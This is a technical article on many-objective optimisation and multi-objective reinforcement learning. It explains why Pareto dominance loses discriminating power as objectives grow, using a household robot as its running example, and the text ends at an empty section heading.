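# Many-objective scaling and dominance resistance: why Pareto search weakens as objectives are added, and what can be done

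## Objectives, dominance and the search for a Pareto front

Multi-objective optimisation deals with problems that have several objectives, where improving one often worsens another. For example, a water authority that fills its reservoir for the irrigation season also raises the risk of a flood. Much of the early research concerned problems with two objectives, and methods that work well on those often work badly with five or ten. The study of these larger problems is called many-objective optimisation.

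Part of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. After every action it receives a reward, which is one number in ordinary reinforcement learning but a list of numbers, one for each objective, in multi-objective reinforcement learning.

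Take a household robot. Its owner wants it to be useful, which means finishing chores, and also wants it to be safe in four ways: it should not break things, should not bump into people or pets, should not pass on private information, and should stop when told to. Each of these five is an objective, a quantity that the designer keeps as its own number. With m for the number of objectives, m = 5 here. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the reward lists that the robot collects step by step, the return vector of a policy π is

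V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over chance events and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(π) has m entries, and larger is better on all of them, so breakages enter with a minus sign.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons not to add the five numbers up at once, one of which concerns a robot that has destroyed a vase. With a single score, an engineer investigating the accident learns only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate objectives, the engineer can see that swerving would have nearly eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The engineer can then dispute that estimate or the weight given to the dog's safety.

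### Dominance and the front

A single score ranks all policies from worst to best, but return vectors give only a partial order. Policy π Pareto-dominates (or simply dominates) policy π′ if Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) on every objective i and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) on at least one. Weak dominance drops the second condition, so two policies with identical return vectors weakly dominate each other. If each of two policies is better than the other on some objective, neither dominates, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

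Dominance assumes only that people prefer more of any objective, other things being equal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, remark that it is hard to think of a preference that breaks this rule without a highly unnatural notion of reward. We can therefore discard a dominated policy without knowing whose preferences it must serve.

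The Pareto front is the set of achievable return vectors that no achievable policy dominates. A search method can compare only the policies it has tried. Within that sample, a policy is non-dominated if no other member dominates it. A policy can therefore be non-dominated among twenty poor ones and still be far from the front.

Suppose that the robot has only three possible policies and, for the moment, two objectives, each with a score from 0 to 10.

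| Policy | Usefulness | Property safety | Weighted sum, 0.8 on usefulness | Weighted sum, 0.5 on each | Weighted sum, 0.2 on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Careful | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 |

No policy here dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A fourth policy with returns (4, 5) would not be on the front, because the balanced policy matches it on safety and beats it on usefulness.

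### Weighted sums, and what they miss

A scalarization is a function that turns a return vector into one number. The usual choice is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₘVₘ. The entries of the weight vector w are non-negative, add up to one, and determine how much each objective counts. The convex coverage set consists of the return vectors that are best for at least one weight vector.

The balanced policy is not in it. With weight w on usefulness, the brisk policy scores 2 + 8w, the careful one 10 − 8w and the balanced one 5. The higher of the first two scores is always at least 6, so the balanced policy is not the best under any weighting. If its returns had been (7, 7), it would have scored highest for every w between 3/8 and 5/8.

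People sometimes want a policy that is not optimal under any weighted sum of the objectives. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company choosing among three sites. Two hold one mineral each, and the third holds smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly serves two kinds of client, even though no pair of prices per kilo would justify the choice. The owner is implicitly using a non-linear scalarization. In the robot's case, an owner who judges each policy by the worse of its two scores would rate the three policies 2, 5 and 2 and pick the balanced one.

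If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between brisk and careful, its average returns are (6, 6), which dominate (5, 5), so the balanced policy is no longer on the front. More generally, Hayes and colleagues explain that once a designer allows random mixtures, the convex coverage set is enough to construct a policy for any preference that respects dominance, provided that the preference applies to average returns. The owner who looks at the worse score gets 6 from the coin-tossing robot on average returns, but only 2 on any single day, because the robot is then either brisk or careful. Hayes and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where the single outcome counts, and where patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Which set of policies is worth finding therefore depends on what the designer knows about the preferences and on which policies are acceptable.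 Hayes and colleagues recommend settling both before choosing an algorithm, and advise against making the whole Pareto front the target by default.

### One policy or many

If the manufacturer knows the owner's weights before training and a weighted sum is adequate, the programmer can combine the rewards into that sum and train the robot in the ordinary way. Some researchers hold that this is always possible in principle. The best-known form of this view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which states that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

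Roijers and colleagues reply that the conversion has two steps, either of which can fail in practice. The first is to specify the scalarization. The second is to construct a single-reward problem whose expected return equals the scalarized value. With a non-linear scalarization, the rewards may no longer add up over time, and most standard algorithms require additive rewards.

The first step most often fails because nobody knows the preferences at training time. Roijers and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the weights become known only later. A public transport system might trade commuters' time against pollution, with pollution credits whose market price changes daily. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible, so the operator computes in advance a set of plans that contains a best one for every price. In the second case, explicit weights are never available. If a new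 train line would spoil a beautiful view, a planning committee may be unable to put a number on the loss, and its members may disagree. They can still choose from a range of worked-out plans. Decision analysts have long found that people choose among actual alternatives more easily than they weigh hypothetical trade-offs.

A household robot fits both descriptions. The manufacturer does not know which family will buy it, and a family may not know how much speed it would give up to protect its vases until it has seen the options. People also change their minds, and seeing results can change the list of objectives. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller with one objective for pollution. When a map of the outcome shows high pollution around a school, the designers split that objective into one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. Revisions like this increase m.

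Single-policy methods return one policy for a preference fixed beforehand, while multi-policy methods return a set of policies from which a person or a later calculation selects. The simplest multi-policy method reruns a single-policy method with different weights. Others learn the whole set in one process. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two current ways to do this. One trains many policies in parallel, and the other trains a single neural network that takes the weight vector as input and adapts its behaviour to it. Having many objectives mainly causes difficulty for multi-policy methods, because a single-policy method with a known scalarization has a complete ranking however large m is.

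### Searching with a population

Much of what researchers know about many-objective optimization comes from evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. A candidate may be a policy, an engine design or a string of bits. These algorithms suit the search for a Pareto front because a population can spread along the front, so one run yields many trade-offs.

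The standard example is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, call it the most prominent algorithm of its kind and count more than 40,000 citations. It starts from N random candidates and then repeats a short loop:

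1. Choose parents from the population, recombine them and make small random changes, until there are N offspring.
2. Pool parents and offspring, 2N in all, and sort them into layers. The first layer holds the non-dominated members of the pool. Set these aside, and the non-dominated members of the remainder form the second layer, and so on.
3. Fill the next population with whole layers, best first, until a layer no longer fits.
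4. From that layer, take the candidates with the most empty space around them until the population again has N members.

With N = 100, the pool holds 200 candidates. If the first layer has 60 members and the second 70, all 60 survive, along with the 40 least crowded of the 70. Because parents compete with their offspring, the algorithm does not discard a good candidate merely because it is old. The algorithm uses the same two criteria to choose parents in step 1. It draws two candidates at random and picks the one from the better layer, or the less crowded one if both come from the same layer.

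Dominance moves the population towards the front, and a diversity rule spreads it out. NSGA-II's diversity rule is the crowding distance, which estimates how far away a candidate's nearest neighbours are on each objective. Other algorithms use different diversity rules, but many also apply dominance first and diversity second.

Hayes and colleagues work through a small example in which the task is to run a dam to meet the demand for water without flooding the land upstream. One method scores policies by layer and crowding distance, as NSGA-II does, and learns a probability distribution from which it can draw many different policies. Training took 30 rounds with 50 policies in each. Of the last 50, 48 came reasonably close to the estimated front, and 11 were non-dominated. For comparison, they trained a closely related single-objective method 30 times, each time with randomly drawn weights.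 Although the weights covered the whole range, most of these runs ended at nearly the same trade-off. This is a single example with only two objectives, where dominance could still distinguish most of the 50 policies.

### Where "many" begins

Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, proposed the name "evolutionary many-objective optimisation" for work on problems with more objectives, when most research on evolutionary multi-objective algorithms dealt with two. "Many-objective" now usually means more than three objectives. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, use this definition, as do Hayes and colleagues. Some theoretical papers use a lower threshold. Zheng and Doerr include any problem with more than two objectives, because the behaviour they prove for NSGA-II already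 changes between two and three.

The household robot has five objectives, which makes it a many-objective problem by the usual convention. Most tests of multi-objective reinforcement learning have too few objectives to qualify. Park and Sung put the typical benchmark at two to four. A common source of test problems is MO-Gymnasium, an open-source library with more than 20 environments, according to *C-MORL* (2024). *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses six simulated robots from it. Four have two objectives, velocity and energy use, and the other two have three. Some tasks elsewhere have more. *C-MORL* includes one with six objectives, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one with five, made by adding the angular velocity of each elbow to a robot's speed in two directions and its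 energy cost.

Practical problems often have many objectives. Hayes and colleagues mention a traffic-control study with 11 objectives and an analysis that used 17 to evaluate the purchase of a single tank. In 2021 they found only minimal work on many-objective planning and reinforcement learning. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2026), Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues still report that multi-policy methods often scale poorly and that the area needs more research.

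Two things go wrong as m grows. The first is that the dominance relation becomes, as Allmendinger and colleagues put it, less discriminative, so ranking by dominance gives the search less and less guidance. A policy escapes dominance by a rival if it beats that rival on just one objective, and every added objective is another chance to do so. For example, a robot that is slow, clumsy and indiscreet stays in the first layer if it obeys stop commands slightly more reliably than any other.

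The second concerns the size of the Pareto front. The front is typically a curve with two conflicting objectives, a surface with three, and (m − 1)-dimensional with m. Purshouse and Fleming note that the number of points needed to represent it at a fixed resolution grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They add that even if a search could find such a set, the amount of information might overwhelm the person who must pick one solution.

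## How the share of non-dominated solutions grows with each objective

Suppose two policies, A and B, are drawn at random, their scores are independent across objectives, and ties never happen. A has an even chance of beating B on any single objective, so it beats B on all m objectives with probability 1/2^m. B has the same chance of beating A on all of them. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore 1/2^(m−1), the formula that Allmendinger and colleagues use, so each added objective halves the share of pairs that dominance can rank. That share is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/4 for three, 1/16 for five, 1/512 for ten and about one in 524,000 for twenty.

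This argument depends only on the order of the scores. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Gaussian to stable and back* that any continuous distributions give the same counts, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the scores on it. The counts are therefore the same whether the robot's designer measures breakages per year or the logarithm of their cost.

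### From pairs to populations

A search method compares each candidate with a whole population, so many others might dominate it. Among n random candidates with m objectives, each of the other n − 1 dominates a given candidate with probability 1/2^m, so the chance that at least one does is at most (n − 1)/2^m. On average, then, at least a share 1 − (n − 1)/2^m of the population is non-dominated, a bound that is useful when m is large. For 100 candidates and ten objectives, it is 1 − 99/1024, or about 90%.

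For five objectives the same expression is negative and therefore useless, but there is an exact count. Write A(n, m) for the expected number of non-dominated candidates among n, and line the candidates up from best to worst on the last objective. Only the candidates ahead of it in the line can dominate the one in position k. That candidate is therefore non-dominated exactly when none of the first k − 1 beats it on all of the remaining m − 1 objectives. Since the objectives are independent, the first k candidates are an ordinary random sample on those remaining objectives, and each of them has the same chance, A(k, m − 1)/k, of being non-dominated there. Adding up over all positions gives

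A(n, m) = A(1, m−1)/1 + A(2, m−1)/2 + … + A(n, m−1)/n, with A(k, 1) = 1

because a single objective always has exactly one winner. For two objectives the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 when n = 100. Feeding the two-objective values back into the formula gives the count for three objectives, and so on.

| Objectives | Chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other | Expected number non-dominated among 100 |
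|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 14.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27.9 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 43.9 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 72.5 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 93.8 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 99.99 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trace the study of such counts to the statisticians Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel. In computer science the usual starting point is a 1978 paper by Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson on the average number of maxima in a set of vectors. For a fixed number of objectives m and a very large number of candidates n, the count grows like (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) quotes this formula along with a variance of the same order, which means that the count stays close to its average in large samples. Textbooks often give only this formula, but it can be far off at the sizes that search methods use. For 100 candidates, it gives 16 with four objectives, where the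 exact count is 28, and 2.6 with ten objectives, where the exact count is 94.

The formula fails once m is no longer small compared with ln n, which is 4.6 for a population of 100. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, let m and n grow together. They prove that a given candidate's chance of being non-dominated tends to zero if m stays below c ln n for some fixed c < 1, and to one if m stays above c ln n for some fixed c > 1. An approximation by Hwang, which they reproduce, puts the chance near one half at m = ln n. In the table, the share passes one half between five and six objectives, a little later than the approximation implies.

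A larger population could in principle compensate, but keeping the non-dominated share near one half requires about e ≈ 2.7 times as many candidates for each added objective. Ten objectives would need roughly 22,000 candidates, and twenty would need nearly 500 million.

Dominance disappears from the sample altogether at a higher threshold, which Ilienko and Jin place at (2/ln 2) ln n, or about 2.9 ln n. For a population of 100, this is 13 objectives. The threshold exceeds ln n because a large sample can contain a few dominated candidates even when each one is very likely to be non-dominated. At the threshold, the number of dominated candidates follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. When m is somewhat lower, between about 2.3 and 2.5 times ln n, Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that this number varies mainly because of rare candidates that dominate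 unusually many others.

### Measurements on random populations

Allmendinger and colleagues checked the effect on NK-landscapes, a family of artificial problems with adjustable interaction between the parts of a solution. Each solution is a string of bits, and its value on an objective is the average of the bits' contributions to that objective. A bit's contribution depends on its own value and the values of k other bits, and is a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random for each combination of those values. With k = 0, each bit acts alone. Larger values of k make the problem more rugged, meaning that flipping one bit changes many contributions at once. Most of their experiments used ten-bit strings (1,024 possible solutions) with k = 0, and 30 random instances for each number of objectives from 2 to 20.

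In random populations of ten, about 30% of the solutions were non-dominated with two objectives, 50% with three, more than 70% with four and more than 90% with six. The recursion gives 29%, 51%, 69% and 89%. Larger populations had lower shares, but with 12 or more objectives the share exceeded 90% at every population size tested. Single solutions were also compared with groups of random rivals. With two objectives, a solution was not dominated about 70% of the time against one rival, but less than 2% of the time against 1,000. With more than 12 objectives, no rival dominated it over 90% of the time, regardless of the size of the group.

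A second test used separate random pairs. If μ pairs are independent, the chance that dominance ranks none of them is (1 − 1/2^(m−1))^μ. This formula fitted the measurements well, with small but significant differences that Allmendinger and colleagues traced to accidental correlations between the objectives of particular instances. The exponent magnifies the effect of these correlations. With ten objectives and 1,000 pairs, the formula gives 14%, but if a slight correlation raised the chance of dominance in each pair from 1/512 to 1/400, the result would be 8%.

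These populations are random, but an evolutionary algorithm's population is random only at the start. NSGA-II discards the worst-ranked layers first, so after even one round the survivors are more often non-dominated than a random sample of the same size. Corne and Knowles (2007), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, list the prevalence of non-dominated solutions as one of three suspected reasons why the favoured algorithms scale poorly.

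### Correlated objectives

The household robot's objectives violate the independence assumption because some are positively correlated and others negatively. A slow robot breaks fewer things and bumps into fewer people, so those two objectives tend to improve together. It also finishes fewer chores, so usefulness tends to fall as they improve. Dominance becomes more common when objectives are positively correlated and rarer when they are negatively correlated.

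The effect of correlation between objectives can be calculated in one case. Suppose a policy's score on each of m objectives is the sum of a part specific to that objective and a part common to all, such as general competence, and all the parts are independent normal variables with the same spread. Any two objectives then have a correlation of 1/2. Policy A dominates policy B if B's lead in the common part is smaller than A's lead in every specific part, where a lead can be negative. These m + 1 leads are independent and have the same distribution, so B's is the smallest with probability 1/(m + 1). The chance that either policy dominates the other is therefore 2/(m + 1). With ten objectives that is 18%, compared with 0.2% for independent objectives. The chance still falls as objectives are added, but it doesn't halve each time as it does when they are independent.

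In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) built a version of the NK benchmark with an adjustable correlation ρ, the same for every pair of objectives. They used 18-bit strings and examined all 262,144 solutions of each instance. With five mildly conflicting objectives (ρ = −0.2), about one solution in ten was non-dominated, or some 26,000. The recursion for five independent objectives gives about 1,300. With five closely aligned objectives (ρ = 0.9), about one in 10,000 was non-dominated, or some 26, which is about the same share as with two mildly conflicting objectives (ρ = −0.2).

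Twenty objectives cannot all conflict strongly with one another, although some pairs among them can. If m objectives each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance m + m(m − 1)ρ. A variance cannot be negative, so ρ cannot be lower than −1/(m − 1). This limit is −1 for two objectives, −0.25 for five and about −0.05 for twenty. Positive correlation has no such limit, and ρ can be as high as 1 for any number of objectives.

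A shared budget produces conflict of this kind. Suppose a robot divides a fixed amount of attention among its objectives, so that its scores are non-negative and add up to at most 1, and that all such score lists are equally likely. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses random points like these and counts the Pareto records, which are points that no earlier point dominates. With n points and m objectives, the expected number of records grows like n^(1−1/m), whereas with independent objectives it grows only like a power of ln n. For two objectives and 10,000 points, the paper's formula gives about 345 records, compared with about 49 for independent objectives.

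Correlation between objectives can reduce the number of non-dominated solutions, but it does not necessarily make the problem easier to solve, because the remaining solutions may still be hard to find.

### Ties and coarse scores

The assumption of no ties matters just as much when scores are coarse. Suppose each objective is a test that a policy passes or fails with equal probability. For two policies A and B, three of the four equally likely outcomes on one test leave A at least as good as B, so A is at least as good on all m tests with probability (3/4)^m. Subtracting the probability that their results are identical, (1/2)^m, gives the chance that A dominates B. Either policy could dominate, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2[(3/4)^m − (1/2)^m]. For ten tests this is 11%, more than fifty times the figure for continuous scores.

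Jacobovic and Zuk give an exact formula for the probability that a pass/fail candidate is non-dominated. With 100 candidates and ten tests, it is 16%, compared with 94% for continuous scores. If the number of tests, m, stays fixed while the sample grows, the non-dominated share approaches 1/2^m, because eventually some candidate passes every test, and then only candidates that pass every test are non-dominated.

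Coarse scoring therefore delays the loss of dominance but does not prevent it. Jacobovic and Zuk's theorem uses a stricter notion of dominance, in which an identical rival also counts against a candidate. When half of the candidates pass each test, the transition under this notion comes at about 2.9 ln n objectives, or 13 for a population of 100, and their numerical results suggest the same for ordinary dominance. Coarse scoring also hides differences between candidates, since a pass/fail test treats a robot that breaks one vase a year and a robot that narrowly passes the limit as equals.

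### Policies with estimated returns

So far we have assumed that each candidate's scores are known exactly. A policy's scores rarely are, because its return vector is an average over chance events, and a designer who has watched a robot for 50 trial days can only estimate that average.

Suppose that A truly dominates B, and that the estimates put A ahead on any one objective with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the designer sees the true dominance across m objectives with probability 0.95^m, which is 90% for two objectives, 77% for five, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (2019) describes multiplying the probabilities in this way to calculate dominance under uncertainty. The product is only a rough guide if the errors are correlated, as they may well be when scores come from the same trial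 days, since one chaotic afternoon can distort several at once.

When objectives are independent, noise does not raise the number of non-dominated candidates, because the noisy scores are also independent and the original count still applies. Noise does change which pairs look ranked. With ten objectives, pairs in which A wins on nine and B on one are ten times as common as pairs in which A wins on all ten. Each has about a 3% chance of looking like dominance by A. Together with rarer mistakes, these false cases exactly replace the 40% of true ones that the noise hides. Dominance still ranks one pair in 512, but two in five of those rankings are wrong. When objectives are strongly aligned, noise does raise the share of non-dominated candidates. If one candidate in every pair is better on all ten objectives, exact scores would rank every pair, but noisy scores rank only 60%.

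Noise does lasting damage in algorithms that keep their best candidates from round to round. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025) explain in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* that a candidate with a lucky first estimate may stay in NSGA-II's first layer permanently unless the algorithm evaluates it again. With many objectives, a lucky estimate on just one of them can be enough to put a candidate in that layer.

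The obvious remedy is to run more trials, and the number needed grows slowly with m. To detect a true dominance over ten objectives with probability 0.95, each comparison must be correct with probability 0.995. If errors are roughly normal, this takes about 2.4 times as many trials per policy as a single objective would, and twenty objectives take about 2.9 times as many. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) gives a similar error bound for a method that tries options repeatedly to find the non-dominated ones, with the number of objectives entering the exponent only through its logarithm. Both calculations assume that the differences between policies stay fixed as objectives are added. In practice, adding objectives makes it more likely that two policies are nearly equal on one of them, and telling them apart on that objective can take far more trials.

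Some schemes for reducing the number of evaluations rely on dominance, so they stop working when candidates no longer dominate one another. Budszuhn and colleagues describe one that gives more evaluations to candidates that dominate a larger part of the population. If no candidate dominates any other, every candidate gets the maximum number, which is the uniform allocation the scheme was meant to avoid. Their own method uses the spread of past evaluations to estimate the probability that no member of the current front dominates a candidate, then uses that probability to decide whether to evaluate the candidate again.

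## How many points it takes to represent a front

Even a search that could always tell good candidates from bad ones would have to return enough of them to show which trade-offs are available, and that number also grows with each objective. For any fixed set of the household robot's four safety scores, there is a highest usefulness that any policy reaches. The front is therefore a surface over four numbers, or over m − 1 numbers for m objectives. Dividing the range of each number into ten steps gives 10^(m−1) combinations, which is 100 for three objectives, 10,000 for five and a billion for ten.

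A real front need not fill this grid. If ten objectives share a fixed budget, so that their scores add up to 1, most combinations are impossible. *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* (Jiang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives 220 as the usual number of points for ten objectives with three divisions on each, which is the number of ways to distribute three equal thirds of the budget among the ten objectives. With ten divisions, the same formula gives 92,378 points, far fewer than a billion. But the average score on such a front is 0.1, so a step of 0.1 is as large as a typical score. Measuring accuracy as a percentage of the score avoids this problem.

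### Covering the front to within a fixed factor

In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000), Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied how to choose which websites to query when cost, delay and quality all matter. They call a set of solutions an ε-approximate Pareto curve if, for every achievable solution, the set has a member within a factor 1 + ε of it on every objective. With ε = 0.1, for any achievable solution, the set contains one that is at most about 10% worse on each objective. They proved that there is always such a set whose size is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε but exponential in the number of objectives.

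The proof uses a grid. Assuming all scores are positive, we set one objective aside and cut the range of each of the others into strips whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end. In each nonempty cell, we keep the policy that scores best on the objective set aside. Any other policy in the cell beats it by at most a factor of 1 + ε on the gridded objectives, and doesn't beat it at all on the remaining one. One policy per cell is therefore enough, and the bound on the number of cells has exponent m − 1 because m − 1 objectives are gridded. *How good is the Chord algorithm?* (Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, 2013) gives the bound as O((b/ε)^(m−1)), where all scores lie between 2^(−b) and 2^b.

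Suppose every score lies between 1 and 100. The number of strips per objective is ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3, rounded up to 49. Three objectives need at most 49² = 2,401 policies, and six need at most 49⁵, or about 282 million. A cruder approximation lowers the bound, but each added objective still multiplies it by the number of strips.

| Accuracy | Strips per objective | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 6 objectives | 10 objectives |
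|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 49 | 49 | 2,401 | 282 million | 1.6 quadrillion |
| ε = 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 144 | 248,832 | 5.2 billion |
| ε = 1 | 7 | 7 | 49 | 16,807 | 40 million |

These are upper bounds, and an easy problem may need far fewer policies. For example, a single point is enough if one policy is best on every objective.

The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the set. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that, for a fixed number of objectives, the set can be found in polynomial time exactly when a simpler problem can be solved efficiently. In that problem, one is given a target for each objective and must either produce a solution that meets them all or report that no solution exceeds them all by a factor of 1 + ε. Their method solves this problem at every corner of a grid, and the number of corners is exponential in m as well. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff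 Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives a method for approximating the front of policies in a decision problem with long-run average rewards. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, but again exponential in the number of objectives.

### Counting exact trade-offs

If each of the m objectives can take only c values, a front has at most c^(m−1) points. Among more than c^(m−1) different return vectors, at least two must agree on the first m − 1 objectives, and the one with the better last score dominates the other. Allmendinger and colleagues note that this bound is tight, up to the choice of the constant c, for many classical problems, including the shortest path and travelling salesperson problems.

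*On the number of non-dominated points of a multicriteria optimization problem* (Bazgan, Jamain and Vanderpooten) derives the exact maximum number of points on a front when each of m objectives can take c values. For large c, the maximum is about 3/4 of c^(m−1) with three objectives and 2/3 with four. In the paper's example, a network must connect 101 sites with 100 links, and each link has three whole-number costs from 0 to 10. Total costs run from 0 to 1,000, so c = 1,001. There are 101^99 possible networks, but the front has at most 751,501 points. For the household robot, with five objectives graded from 0 to 9, the maximum is 6,000, out of 100,000 possible grade lists.

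The grid bound is not far from what the worst case requires. If each objective has 49 possible scores, spaced evenly by ratio from 1 to 100, each score is slightly more than 1.1 times the one below. With three objectives, up to 1,801 combinations of these scores can form a front. Each combination beats every other by more than 10% on at least one objective, so none can approximate another to within 10%. A set with ε = 0.1 must therefore contain all 1,801, compared with the grid bound of 2,401. With six objectives, the numbers are about 155 million and 282 million.

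Measured fronts are smaller than these extremes but also grow quickly with the number of objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues counted every Pareto-optimal string in the ten-bit NK-landscapes described earlier. Fewer than 5% of the 1,024 strings were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about 50% with seven and more than 99% with twenty. The halfway point is close to the ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 objectives given by the rule for random samples. With twenty objectives, a program that returned random strings would nearly always return Pareto-optimal ones, so being on the front would be almost no reason to prefer a solution.

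In larger search spaces, a smaller share of solutions is Pareto-optimal, but the number of them is higher. *An Analysis on Selection for High-Resolution Approximations in Many-objective Optimization* (Aguirre, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2014) enumerated one 20-bit landscape for each number of objectives from three to six, and found 152, 1,554, 6,265 and 16,845 Pareto-optimal solutions among about a million strings. A population of 200 could hold the entire front with three objectives, but only 1.2% of it with six.

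Optimal solutions also lie further apart as objectives are added. In experiments by Allmendinger and colleagues, two Pareto-optimal strings had much more in common than two random strings when there were few objectives. Beyond 13 objectives, they differed in as many bits as random strings do, five out of ten on average. Allmendinger and colleagues suspect that blindly recombining two such parents preserves little of what made either one good. Distances between return vectors grew almost linearly with the number of objectives, so a fixed number of points leaves wider gaps.

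### The cost of keeping and evaluating the points

Many algorithms store non-dominated solutions in an archive, separate from the population. To add a candidate, the algorithm checks whether any archived solution dominates it and removes those that the candidate dominates. With m objectives and N archived solutions, this takes up to mN comparisons of single scores. If N grows to c^(m−1), one update can take up to m·c^(m−1) comparisons.

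Some data structures arrange the archive as a tree, so that one comparison can rule out a whole branch. Allmendinger and colleagues tested a plain list, two such trees (Quad Tree and ND-Tree) and another structure, MFront II, by giving each one all 65,536 strings of a 16-bit landscape in random order, with 3 to 20 objectives. The plain list was fastest with three or four objectives, because it stayed short and most new strings were soon compared with a member that dominated them. With more objectives, one of the two trees was always fastest, while MFront II performed worst overall. With few objectives, the time per update grew more slowly than the archive, but from about eight objectives on, it grew in proportion to the archive for every method, including the trees, because they all use dominance to skip comparisons. If no string dominates another, a plain list must compare every pair, or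 about 2.1 billion pairs for 65,536 strings.

An archive of policies needs more memory than an archive of bit strings, since each member may be a neural network. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for policies that take preferences as input, says that methods that maintain a large population struggle to keep a good resolution with many objectives, partly because of the computing and memory they need. A small network with 100,000 parameters takes about 0.4 megabytes, so the 282 million policies in the six-objective example would fill more than 100 terabytes. A single network that takes the preference weights as input avoids this storage, but it must still perform well across an (m − 1)-dimensional range of weights.

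Sometimes evaluation time is the tighter limit. Jiang and colleagues mention vehicle designs that take about 20 hours each to evaluate, and methods for such problems are often limited to a few hundred evaluations. Evaluating 300 of these designs one at a time would take 250 days. With ten objectives, 300 points are too few to fill even a grid with two steps per dimension, which has 2⁹ = 512 cells.

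### When only weighted sums matter

Roijers and colleagues point out that, for preferences over average returns, a method that returns a set of policies needs to cover the whole Pareto front only if preferences may be non-linear and policies must be deterministic. Otherwise the convex coverage set is enough, and it can be much smaller.

Allowing mixtures can greatly reduce the number of policies needed to represent a front. In the shared-budget example, where ten scores add up to 1, the best policy for any weighted sum puts the whole budget into the objective with the largest weight. Ten policies therefore cover every weight vector, and their mixtures reach every other point on the front. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis observe in *Succinct approximate convex Pareto curves* that a set whose mixtures approximate the front can be arbitrarily smaller than one whose individual members must approximate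 it.

The saving depends on the front being flat or nearly flat. On a curved front, straight lines between neighbouring points fall short of the curve, and the shortfall grows with the square of the spacing. On a quarter circle of radius 1, seven evenly spaced points keep the shortfall below 0.01. Reducing the shortfall a hundredfold takes about ten times as many points. Daskalakis and colleagues report that, with two objectives, a convex curve of length L needs at most about √(L/ε) points for a shortfall of ε, and that some curves, such as circular arcs, need that many.

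With more objectives, the same reasoning applies in each of the front's m − 1 dimensions. If the front curves in every direction, the number of points grows roughly like (1/√ε)^(m−1), compared with (1/ε)^(m−1) when mixtures do not count. For the robot's five objectives and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 points instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Restricting preferences to weighted sums halves the exponent of 1/ε on such a front, but the exponent still rises with every added objective.

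An exact convex coverage set can be very large even with only two objectives. In a decision problem with finitely many situations and actions, any given weighted sum of the objectives has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. There are finitely many such policies, so a finite convex coverage set exists even when the front has infinitely many points. However, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) constructs two-objective problems in which the number of corners on the front grows faster than any fixed power of the number of situations. An exact convex coverage set must include every corner. Approximation avoids this problem with two objectives, and 49 policies still suffice in the earlier example, but the number of policies needed still grows with m.

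### What a person can use

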